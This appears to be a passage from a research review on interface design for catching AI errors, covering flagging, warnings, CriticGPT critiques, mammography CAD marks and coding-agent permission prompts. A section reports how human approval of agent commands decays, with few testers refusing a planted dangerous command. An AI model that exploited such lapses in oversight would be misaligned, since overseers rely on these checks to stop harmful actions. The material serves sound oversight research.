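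A system that flags every claim of a certain type can also check each one automatically and keep the flag only on those that seem wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of checking on legal excerpts in which about a quarter of the citations were wrong, mostly because the researchers had altered them. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score (a combination of recall and precision) was 55.0%, which implies that roughly 41% of its flags were correct. If it had flagged every citation, about 25% of the flags would have been correct. It was weakest on page numbers, where it caught only 52.8% of the errors.

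### What readers already suspect

Before designing U-Lens, Mei and colleagues studied how 12 daily users of language models decide what to doubt. Each participant read a biography, an account of an event and a scientific explanation, all written by Qwen3-8B. They thought aloud as they highlighted anything that seemed uncertain.

Exact dates, numbers, names and titles often made participants suspicious, partly because some believed that models invent precise details. Participants also doubted vague explanations, passages packed with details, and statements that contradicted each other or what they already knew. Those who knew little about a topic tended to doubt the whole text rather than particular points.

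The type of claim affected what participants wanted to do next. For a name, date, number or place, they usually preferred a web search, which they expected to be quick. For a vague statement or an unfamiliar term, they were more likely to ask the model to explain. If a whole passage seemed doubtful, they rarely considered checking each claim, and preferred to ask for a new version, consult another model or ignore the passage. So a search link would be more useful beside a flagged date than beside a muddled explanation.

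The researchers had asked participants to look for doubtful text, which most readers of an AI answer don't do. They also did not test whether the highlighted passages were wrong. Still, the study raises the possibility that flags on dates and numbers would mostly mark claims readers already doubt. A flag might add more on a claim that looks safe, such as one with a genuine source. Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model wrote that SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The model cited a real paper and gave its details correctly, but that paper says the answers should not change over time.

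Some users would welcome this kind of information. In their survey, Kelley and colleagues asked people what else they wanted to know about AI mistakes, and one replied, "What categories are more reliable?"

### Telling people where an AI fails

There is almost no direct evidence on whether warnings about kinds of claims that are often wrong help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI errors and found none that varied the category of content. A study that used only medical answers, for instance, could not show whether people were more careful because the subject was medicine.

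Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) ran the closest test in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answer, and 25 saw both the answer and descriptions of where the AI tended to fail.

The researchers simulated the AI, which let them decide where its errors fell. Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but it did poorly on two weak groups, getting only two of five items right in one and one of five in the other. In the review task, the weak groups were reviews of under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker. When an item from a weak group came up, people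 in the description condition saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

| Task | Overall accuracy | Items with a description |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Higher with AI and descriptions than with no AI | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | Higher with AI and descriptions than with no AI (p = 0.048) | Woodpeckers: higher with descriptions than with AI alone. Wrens: no significant difference |

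The descriptions clearly worked as intended only in the woodpecker task. People could tell the two species apart without help, but many made mistakes when they saw only the AI's answer, and the descriptions prevented much of that error. Adding descriptions to the AI did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any of the tasks compared with the AI alone. Blanchard and colleagues summarize the study as showing better error checking across three domains, which is more than these results support.

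Much of the gain over working alone came from the unmarked items. In the review task, the published confidence intervals imply that people with AI and descriptions scored about 14 percentage points higher overall than people with no AI, and about 20 points higher on the ordinary reviews, which made up two thirds of the task and so account for nearly all of the improvement. On those same reviews, people who saw the AI without descriptions scored about 14 points higher than people with no AI. The remaining difference of about seven points suggests that the descriptions made people more willing to follow the AI on unmarked items, though the paper does not report it as significant.

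A plausible explanation from Cabrera and colleagues is that someone who sees an AI make unexplained mistakes may start to doubt all of its answers, while a description that confines the mistakes to short reviews makes the AI seem dependable on everything else. The AI was right on 95% of the ordinary items, so following it more often raised accuracy. Participants did not report trusting the AI more or finding it more helpful, even where they seem to have relied on it more.

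The researchers think people knew the AI was probably wrong on the marked reviews but did not know whether to overrule it. But each review was either genuine or fake, so anyone who read that the AI was 20% accurate could have reversed its answer and been right 80% of the time. Participants evidently did not do this consistently, which suggests that giving an error rate alone is a poor way to tell people what to do. In the satellite task, people were about 90% accurate without help and noticed the AI's mistakes anyway.

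In these conditions, the AI was wrong on 60% or 80% of the marked items, so people had good reason to distrust it there. Flags on written claims may instead mark a type of claim that is usually right. GPT-5.1's legal citations were wrong about 7% of the time, so if a reader rejected them all, about 93% of those rejections would be mistakes. A flag on that type of claim can help only by getting the reader to check.

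### Warning about new facts, then helping people check them

InkSync, a text editor described in *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023), flags any fact that an AI edit adds to the user's document. For example, it would flag the suggestion of a particular restaurant, but not a correction of "too Paris" to "to Paris". A model can usually identify which facts were not in the original text, even when it can't determine whether they are wrong.

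InkSync had GPT-4 label each edit by type as it wrote it. The researchers labelled 200 edits by hand without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 97.5% of the edits. This figure measures how well InkSync recognizes the type of an edit, not how many of the new facts were wrong.

The process has three stages:

1. **Warn:** a notice beside the edit says that it contains new, unverified information.
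2. **Verify:** the user can click a button to get suggested web searches, then accept or dismiss the edit.
3. **Audit:** after the editing, the user or someone else reviews the document, with all the remaining AI text highlighted and new facts in a different colour.

In one study, 35 participants customized emails from a fictional travel agency about trips to Madagascar, Jordan or Malaysia. The researchers made the AI add subtle factual errors to about half of its suggestions. Each participant edited one email without the warnings and searches and another with them, then audited an email that a participant had edited.

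People kept 23.4% of the wrong edits out of their emails without support and 43.5% with warnings and suggested searches, a significant improvement. When an audit followed, people prevented or detected 73% of the wrong edits in total. Checks took 44 seconds on average, and people opened at least one suggested search in 94% of checks.

The paper's introduction says that verification cut the number of wrong edits people accepted by 44%, but 44% appears to be the share of wrong edits they kept out. The number accepted fell from 2.3 per email to 1.7, or about 26%. People accepted more than half of the errors even with a warning beside each new fact and a search one click away.

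The published comparison covers only wrong edits, so it does not show whether people also dismissed more of the accurate ones. It also does not separate the effect of the warning from that of the searches. The warning may have done little without a quick way to check, or the searches may have helped mainly because the warning showed people when to use them. The planted errors also made the warnings unusually useful. In an ordinary email, most new facts would probably be right, so people might stop clicking.

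### General warnings

Many chatbots show a general notice that the AI can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one such notice on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three cases, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

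The warning made no measurable difference. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with it and 15.3% without it. But the cases were deliberately ambiguous and fitted both diagnoses, so the trial measured willingness to take advice and could not measure error detection. Students also rarely followed the AI in either group, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have had a sizeable effect in either direction.

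Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, found that warnings had a small benefit. They showed 419 people 18 answers each, of which six were genuine, six had minor fabrications and six had major ones. About half of the people saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Those who saw the warning rated the fabricated answers as less accurate than the control group did, but their ratings of genuine answers did not differ significantly.

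A designer would want this pattern because it suggests better judgement and not just more suspicion. But the effect was tiny. The interaction between the warning and the type of answer had an effect size of 0.01, compared with 0.59 for the difference between genuine and fabricated answers. Some fabrications were also easy to spot, such as one that changed "white" to "a brilliant shade of neon green". And participants rated every answer for accuracy, which reminded them to be critical even without the notice.

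The disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment helped people on logic questions but did not measurably help on estimates. Blanchard and colleagues describe another study in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. They conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the approaches they reviewed, and that information about where an AI tends to fail looks more promising but has little evidence to support it.

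People also seem to prefer an instruction to a warning. Kelley and colleagues asked survey participants to mark the parts of sample notices they liked or disliked. "Verify the results" got about four favorable marks for every unfavorable one, while "AI can make mistakes" got about 1.5. The survey did not test whether either phrase led anyone to check.

### Lists that go out of date

The error rate for a given kind of claim can rise or fall from one model to the next. In Liu and colleagues' tests, about 25% of the legal citations from early GPT-3.5 models were wrong. The rate fell to 1.23% with a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. A developer who based a list of warnings on that version of GPT-4o might have dropped legal citations just before they became riskier again. The rate of invented package names has changed much less. The best of the five newer models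 had an error rate of 3.63%, compared with 3.59% for the best model in an earlier study of 2024 models.

The number of errors can also grow while the error rate stays the same. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer open models from the same developers, without internet access. The newer models cited far more sources, so the number of made-up references per answer rose in all four comparisons, even where the share of fake references did not. The researchers suspect that training with search tools taught the models to cite sources routinely, and that the models keep doing so when they can't search. A list of error-prone claims therefore needs new counts as well as new rates for each model and each set of tools it can use. Cabrera and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis whenever a model changes and updating what users see.

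Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more obscure cases, which take longer to verify. Checking a flagged citation can therefore take a reader more time than it did a year earlier.

### Errors outside the listed types

A list of claim types to flag can be current and still define those types too narrowly. For example, a system that flags only references it cannot find will miss real sources that do not support the claim. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) divides such misrepresentations into nine types and cites a manual review that found quotation errors in about 25% of citations. Flagging every reference would cover these errors, but the reader would still have to compare each source with the claim, and might stop after confirming that the source exists.

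Other errors don't fit an obvious type. In the cardiology answers, a rule that flagged every number would have caught the wrong heart-rate threshold and blood-pressure target. It could easily have missed the answer that extended an exercise recommendation to patients with additional genotypes, because the mistake was in which patients the recommendation covered. A developer could also flag claims about who a recommendation covers, but each added type means flagging more correct claims.

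## Errors that no flag marks, and flags on correct claims

Every flagging system misses some errors. The missed errors do extra harm only if the flags make people read the unmarked text less carefully than they would have read an answer without flags. In that case, people can find fewer errors overall.

Let r be the recall of the flags, f the reader's chance of catching a flagged error, and m the chance of catching an unflagged one. Then:

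Share of errors found = r × f + (1 − r) × m

Let u be the share of errors the same reader would find with no flags. As long as f is greater than m, flags help only if:

r > (u − m) / (f − m)

A hypothetical reader finds 50% of the errors in plain text. With flags, the same reader finds 90% of flagged errors and 20% of unflagged ones. The break-even recall is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, so the flags must mark more than about 43% of the errors for the reader to find more than in plain text. Flags with a recall of 0.7 raise the share of errors found to 69%, while flags with a recall of 0.3 lower it to 41%.

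The damage comes from the gap between u and m. If this reader caught 40% of unflagged errors instead of 20%, the break-even recall would fall to 0.2. If the reader checked unflagged claims as carefully as before, flags would help at any recall.

Real systems fall on both sides of the 0.43 break-even point. In a test on human-checked claims, flagging the most uncertain fifth caught 55% of the errors when the probe built by Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty, and 35% when token probabilities did. The invented reader would find about 58% of the errors with the probe's flags and 44% with the token-probability flags, compared with 50% in plain text.

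### Cancers that the computer did not mark

Some of the best evidence on missing flags comes from mammography, where software marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 British film readers examined 60 cases with the software's marks. Half of the cases were cancers, including many chosen because the software had missed them. Nineteen other readers later examined the same cases without marks.

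| Share of cancers that readers recalled for tests | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Software marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Software marked only other areas (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Software marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |

The differences were significant in the second and third rows but not in the first. With these results (r = 0.33, f = 0.81, m = 0.39), the formula gives 53%, which matches the observed 52% apart from rounding.

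With u at 0.68, the break-even recall would be about 0.69, but this is too optimistic. The formula uses a single u for all errors, but readers without marks found 90% of the cancers that the software could mark and only 57% of the others. A designer should therefore compare f with how often people catch the errors that the software can flag when they work unaided.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the missed cancers. Readers may have stopped searching too soon when they saw no mark, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and been reassured by the lack of a mark. The second response would be fairly reasonable, because the software put about two marks on an average case, most of them false alarms, so an unmarked case was more informative than a marked one.

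The readers also had little chance to notice that the software had become less reliable. They had used it in an earlier trial in which it missed about 30% of cancers, and nobody told them that it would miss two thirds this time. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Five found its marks more useful because fewer were distracting.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers added the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding them narrows the gap to 61% versus 73%, which is still significant.

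The earlier trial allowed a fairer comparison, because each of its 50 readers examined the same 180 cases with and without marks. It found no average effect. But when Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, they found that the marks had helped some readers and hindered others. With marks, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most skilled found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The researchers chose these groups after looking at the data, so the result needs confirmation, but it fits the formula because the best readers have the most accuracy to lose.

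Incomplete flagging does less harm when readers find few errors on their own. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software marked only 16 of 31 cancers that screening had originally missed, but 19 radiologists found 42.1% of the cancers with it and 32.2% without it. They also recalled 23.9% of healthy women with the software and 16.9% without it, so part of the gain may have come from recalling more women overall.

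Results from routine screening were less encouraging. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* cites a study of 323,973 women in which radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with computer marks and 87.3% without them, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Newer software may do better. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, all three ways of using an AI system raised radiologists' average AUROC from 0.83 to between 0.84 and 0.88.

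However, second readers often fail to find cancers that the first reader missed. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists mammograms that a first reader, either an AI system or another radiologist, had already marked. The second reader confirmed the cancer in 303 of 316 readings when the first had marked it, but found it in only 20 of 52 when the first had missed it. The missed cancers were probably harder to see, and the second readers always saw the first reader's marks, so the study doesn't show how many they would have found on their own.

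### What false alarms cost

A flag on a correct claim makes the reader do a needless check. If the flags have precision p, the reader does (1 − p) / p needless checks for every real error flagged, or about one at 51% precision and six at 14%.

The answers in Zhang and colleagues' tests contained about 15 claims on average, and at the error rate in their human-checked sample, nearly three would be wrong. The next table estimates the extra time readers would spend checking if the probe flagged more claims. The estimates use 2.4 minutes per check, the average pace of the unaided fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues, who rated about 25 sentences an hour.

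| Per 15-claim answer (calculated) | Flag the top 20% | Flag the top 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 3 | 6 |
| Real errors flagged | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Needless checks | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Time on needless checks | 3.5 minutes | 9.4 minutes |

Each additional error flagged therefore means about four more needless checks, which take about ten minutes in total. At InkSync's average of 44 seconds per check, they would take about three minutes.

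The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Zhang and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, flagging claims with an uncertainty score above 0.3 in medical or legal work, 0.5 in customer service and 0.7 in creative writing. Cancer screening also requires choosing a threshold. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of studies covering 447,676 examinations, found that raising one system's threshold from 3 to 9 cut the proportion of false positives from 71.8% to 10.8% but increased the proportion of false negatives from 0.02% to 0.12%.

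False alarms can also make people stop checking flags, as with the programmer who "completely ignored" marks on improbable code. This lowers f, the share of flagged errors that people catch. If f fell from 90% to 60% for the hypothetical reader, the break-even recall would rise from 0.43 to 0.75.

Low precision does not always have this effect. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the computer's marks, yet the number of cancers found rose by 19.5% after the software came into use. Radiologists can often dismiss a bad mark at a glance, but a reader who has to open a source to dismiss a flag will probably tolerate far fewer false alarms.

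### CriticGPT: finding more bugs and inventing some

Some flags come with an explanation of what is wrong. A mistaken explanation can mislead the reader into changing something that was right. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that looked for bugs in code written by ChatGPT.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on human ratings of its answers, and the raters often missed bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that read a question and an answer, quoted suspicious passages and explained what was wrong with each. To train it, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and describe them. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, partly on whether they caught the inserted bug.

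The researchers also tested how the critic affected human reviewers. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code and wrote their own critiques, spending about 50 minutes on each. In some reviews, the form already contained CriticGPT's comments, which the contractors could keep, edit, delete or add to.

- **People alone** missed many bugs but rarely invented any.
- **CriticGPT alone** caught far more of the inserted bugs, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist and more trivial complaints.
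- **People with CriticGPT** wrote much more complete critiques than people alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer invented ones.

The contractors often deleted comments but less often added new ones. They helped mainly by removing false alarms, and there is little sign that they found many of the bugs CriticGPT had missed. Flags can still help a lot, because people found so few of the bugs unaided.

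CriticGPT's designers could choose how many problems it reported. For each answer, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest total:

Total = predicted human rating + bonus × number of quoted passages

When McAleese and colleagues gave longer critiques a larger bonus in selecting CriticGPT's output, the chosen critiques caught more bugs but also invented more. They tested settings that averaged from two to five quoted passages per critique and used four as the standard, but did not know which balance would produce the best training data. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than the model alone could at any setting with a similar rate of invented or trivial problems.

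In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a persuasive critique may have swayed the second rater. In about three quarters of the flagged cases, the critique did not lead to a much lower rating.

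Researchers have since studied whether people can still contribute when the AI is the better checker. Jain and colleagues' combination of people and an AI checker outperformed the checker alone by giving people only the sentences on which the checker had low confidence. But in the October 2026 study by researchers at Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute, people caught fewer of the AI's errors with an assistant than alone.

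### Telling readers what the flags leave out

Zhang and colleagues warn that readers of a partly highlighted answer may reasonably assume that the rest has been checked. They advise designers to say that a low uncertainty score does not guarantee accuracy, and to avoid any visual style that suggests it does. A reader who trusts the unhighlighted claims could miss about a quarter of all the errors in their human-checked sample. Those errors were in claims that the model's repeated answers rarely contradicted, since models can repeat a mistake consistently.

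One remedy is to label the unmarked text "not checked". None of these studies tested that label, but *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested the opposite, a message saying that no cancer was found. In the study, 152 people without medical training looked for cancers in mammograms. Some saw a message only when the software suspected cancer. Others saw a message on every image, such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent". The second group missed more cancers (p = 0.007), and the gap between its miss rates for flagged and unflagged cancers was wider. Highlighting "reliable" text in green could similarly lead people to miss more errors, although the study used mammograms rather than text and had no group that worked without messages.

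Warning people that the software makes mistakes has had limited success. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that a mild warning made no difference. In a second experiment, they told one group to ignore the software's marks because they were often wrong, and told another group to use them. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place (p = 0.04), but not when there was no mark (p = 0.45). When the researchers made cancers rarer, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. A blunt warning may therefore lead people to look beyond a misplaced mark, at least when cancers are common.

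Telling second readers that an AI had made the first reading may make them more skeptical. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, revealing whether the first reader was a person or an AI raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1% (p = 0.029). But second readers' extra scrutiny of the AI's readings mostly led them to remove false alarms, not to find missed cancers.

A more specific notice could state the flags' recall, for example "these marks catch about half of the errors". There is little evidence on whether readers would use such a figure. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* found that radiologists took a system's false-alarm rate into account when the system reported cancer, but not when it reported none. A false-alarm rate reveals little about missed cancers, though, so radiologists might respond differently to a stated recall. Readers of an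 AI answer may find the error rate in the unmarked text easier to use. If Zhang and colleagues' probe flagged a fifth of the claims, the notice could say that about one unmarked claim in ten is wrong.

Developers can estimate that rate by having people check a random sample of unmarked claims. If 21 of 200 are wrong, the estimate is 10.5%, plus or minus about four percentage points. An interface could also ask each reader to check one or two random unmarked claims, which might keep them looking beyond the flags, though none of these studies tested this. At these rates, readers would find an error in about one in ten of those checks, compared with about one in two for flagged claims, so designers would need to persuade readers to do them.

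Showing the flags later has somewhat better support. Kunar and Watson cite an earlier experiment in which people missed fewer cancers when they examined the image before seeing the marks than when they saw both at once. Alberdi and colleagues had also told their participants to look at the films before the marks, but did not make them record a judgement first. An AI interface could hide its flags until the reader has marked the doubtful claims in the plain text, then show both sets together. The reader might still drop a correct suspicion because the interface had not flagged that claim, but the missing flag could not stop the reader from looking for errors before the flags appeared.

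## Effort, repetition and when to interrupt

A flag or a forced question gives the reader a chance to check an AI's answer, but checking takes effort. Whether people make that effort seems to depend on how hard the check is and how much they gain by being right.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports five experiments on this idea, with a total of 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

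The first experiment used small, medium and large mazes. Highlighting the path reduced overreliance on large mazes but made no measurable difference on small or medium ones. The researchers think this is because a small maze takes about as much effort to solve as to check, while tracing a path through a large maze is much easier than finding one. The medium mazes are a weak test of this explanation because the estimate favored highlighting and the uncertainty range included a sizeable benefit.

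Other experiments in the series changed the effort or the reward. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, though this display is in effect a perfect error flag. People also overrelied less when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. They would give up more pay to see the highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones, which suggests they valued the effort it saved.

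Extra pay did not prevent overreliance among Google DeepMind's raters, probably because a persuasive paragraph can mislead even a motivated reader, unlike an obvious error such as a path through a wall.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

A designer can weigh the same costs and benefits before interrupting someone. The rule is to interrupt when:

p × g × L > c

- p is the chance that the AI's answer is wrong.
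- g is the increase in the person's chance of catching an error because of the interruption.
- L is the loss from a missed error.
- c is the cost of the interruption.

Suppose a missed error wastes 60 minutes, an interruption raises detection by 30 percentage points, and each interruption takes one minute. If 5% of answers are wrong, the expected saving per interruption is 0.05 × 0.3 × 60 = 0.9 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes. If 10% are wrong, the expected saving is 1.8 minutes. Interrupting is therefore worthwhile only when the error rate is above about 5.6%.

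The time lost to an interruption should include the time wasted when it makes people reject correct answers. If 10% of answers are wrong, and the interruption makes people reject another 10% of the correct ones, wasting ten minutes each time, that adds an average of 0.9 minutes. The total time lost is then 1.9 minutes, slightly more than the time saved.

This rule treats each answer separately. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, can make an early mistake that spoils everything after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model for scheduling checks in such tasks. For each possible time of the next check, it adds up:

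- the time the person needs to confirm the work so far
- if the work is right, the expected time to finish the task
- if it is wrong, the expected time to find the first error, correct it, redo the later steps and finish

The model weights the last two by their probabilities, then works backwards from the final step to find the schedule with the lowest total. Even a fairly reliable agent may need checks along the way, because one that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of completing ten steps without an error.

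Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Scheduled checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the scheduled checks.

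The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the tasks in this comparison all contained an error. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would have no error, and extra checks would only slow those down. The researchers also assumed in their model that people notice an error when asked to confirm a step, but in their own preliminary study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 tasks.

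### Prompts that people stop reading

People may notice far fewer errors when they see the same kind of prompt all day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone does not show carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. By comparison, users reject 39% of the agent's plans, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

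In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated risk check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default, but did not report how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Differences between people may explain part of the decline, if those who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

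If detection falls that much, later prompts are much less useful. Without a prompt the command would run, so g is the share of dangerous commands that people refuse when prompted. If a dangerous command still loses 60 minutes and a prompt still takes one minute, the break-even risk rises from about 10% at the start of a session to 33% after 50 prompts. A real prompt may take only a few seconds, but the risk needed to justify it would still more than triple over those 50 prompts.

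Users describe similar habits. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and sometimes skipped review when in a hurry. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than growing trust.

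New Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Some of that increase could be justified if users have learned which tasks the agent does well.

Some prompts leave out information that even an attentive reader would need to catch a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the code in that file will do.

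Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research finding that changing how a warning looks can slow the loss of attention to it. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which people ignored warnings less often when the warnings did not compete with their main task. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* instead limits the harm from a careless click. It restricts "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, such as one project folder, so the user sees fewer prompts without giving the agent unlimited permission.

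Repetition can also help people build a skill, as it apparently did for DeepMind's raters. People who click through familiar prompts have little chance to learn, because they rarely find out whether an approval was a mistake.

### Friction in every turn of a chat

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested what happens when every exchange with a chatbot takes extra effort. Twenty-four people wrote texts of 50 to 80 words with six such designs, with an ordinary chatbot and without AI. The last column shows how much each design raised people's sense that the writing was their own, compared with the ordinary chatbot's average of 2.00 on a five-point scale.

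| Design | What it required or changed | Rise in ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | The AI only asked questions | 2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Prompts needed at least 20 words, and replies were about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| Less is More | Each reply was one sentence | 1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | Replies appeared for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 |
| User Echo | Users drafted an answer before seeing the AI's | 1.04 |
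| Hold Reveal | Users held down four keys to read the reply | 1.00 |

All six designs also increased workload and time. The ordinary chatbot took 3.15 minutes per text, and Think Multiplier took more than twice as long. On average, every design took longer than writing without AI, which gives people a good reason to ignore the chatbot, as one participant did with Timer Lockout ("I just wrote it myself").

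Others found ways around the rules, since the software's word count could not ensure that anyone had thought about what they wrote. One person padded prompts with repeated letters to reach the minimum length, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies.

User Echo is the closest of the six to a decide-first design. It caused the smallest increase in frustration, but it was the only one that did not significantly improve people's memory of what they had written. Chen and Gero suggest that people could still adopt the AI's finished text after giving their own idea. The study did not measure error detection, and its opinion questions had no single right answer, so it shows the drawbacks of constant friction but not whether that friction prevents overreliance.

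### Less time to decide

People under time pressure have less time to spare for interruptions, and they may also rely more on the AI. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people choose medicines for fictional aliens by following written rules. Some saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, some saw it after giving a first answer, some got no help, and others got a mixture.

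In the experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure overrelied on the AI more and answered faster when its recommendation came first than in the other conditions. The researchers did not see this pattern among people without time pressure.

An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Once people had worked under time pressure, their behavior changed little when the timer disappeared. If the same happens at work, people may keep rushing through checks after a busy period ends, though this experiment covered only 20 minutes.

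### Interrupting some people, or only some answers

If a system can estimate p, it can interrupt only in the riskiest cases, as Anthropic's automated check does for commands. It can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Noti and Chen in which participants predicted whether people would reoffend. The system showed them the AI's recommendation only when the AI was more likely than they were to be right. Ma and colleagues tested a similar approach on income predictions. In both cases, people with this selective help did better than people alone or the AI alone.

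However, Swaroop and colleagues found that, without time pressure, people who saw a recommendation first on only some questions overrelied on those recommendations more than people who saw one first on every question. People may take the appearance of advice as a sign that it is reliable. The experiment mixed the types of help at random, but this inference would be reasonable if a system chose well when to give advice.

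A system could also adapt to how much each person overrelies on the AI. In both alien experiments, people's overreliance in the first half predicted their overreliance in the second. An exploratory analysis suggested that asking frequent overreliers to decide first could make them more accurate, while people who seldom overrelied might not need the extra step. To identify frequent overreliers, designers would need some cases in which they already knew the AI was wrong.

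In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had software learn which type of help to give. They first had 142 people choose exercises with randomly selected types of help, including an explanation without a recommendation and help that appeared only on request. The software then used information such as the AI's uncertainty and the person's Need for Cognition to estimate which type would lead to the best results in each situation.

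The researchers tested the learned policies on 316 people and then on another 964. Policies trained to maximize accuracy beat the other kinds of AI support in both experiments, and people using them sometimes outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Helping people learn the task was harder. The policy trained for learning beat the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only among people low in Need for Cognition. These people were also unlikely to request help when it was available, so an on-request design may leave them without useful advice.

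Nine of the systems covered by the review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) learned when or how to intervene. Most were simpler, with six using rules or thresholds and the rest always intervening in the same way. According to the review, rules are easier to inspect but can fail when conditions change, while learned policies can adapt to individuals but are harder to verify.

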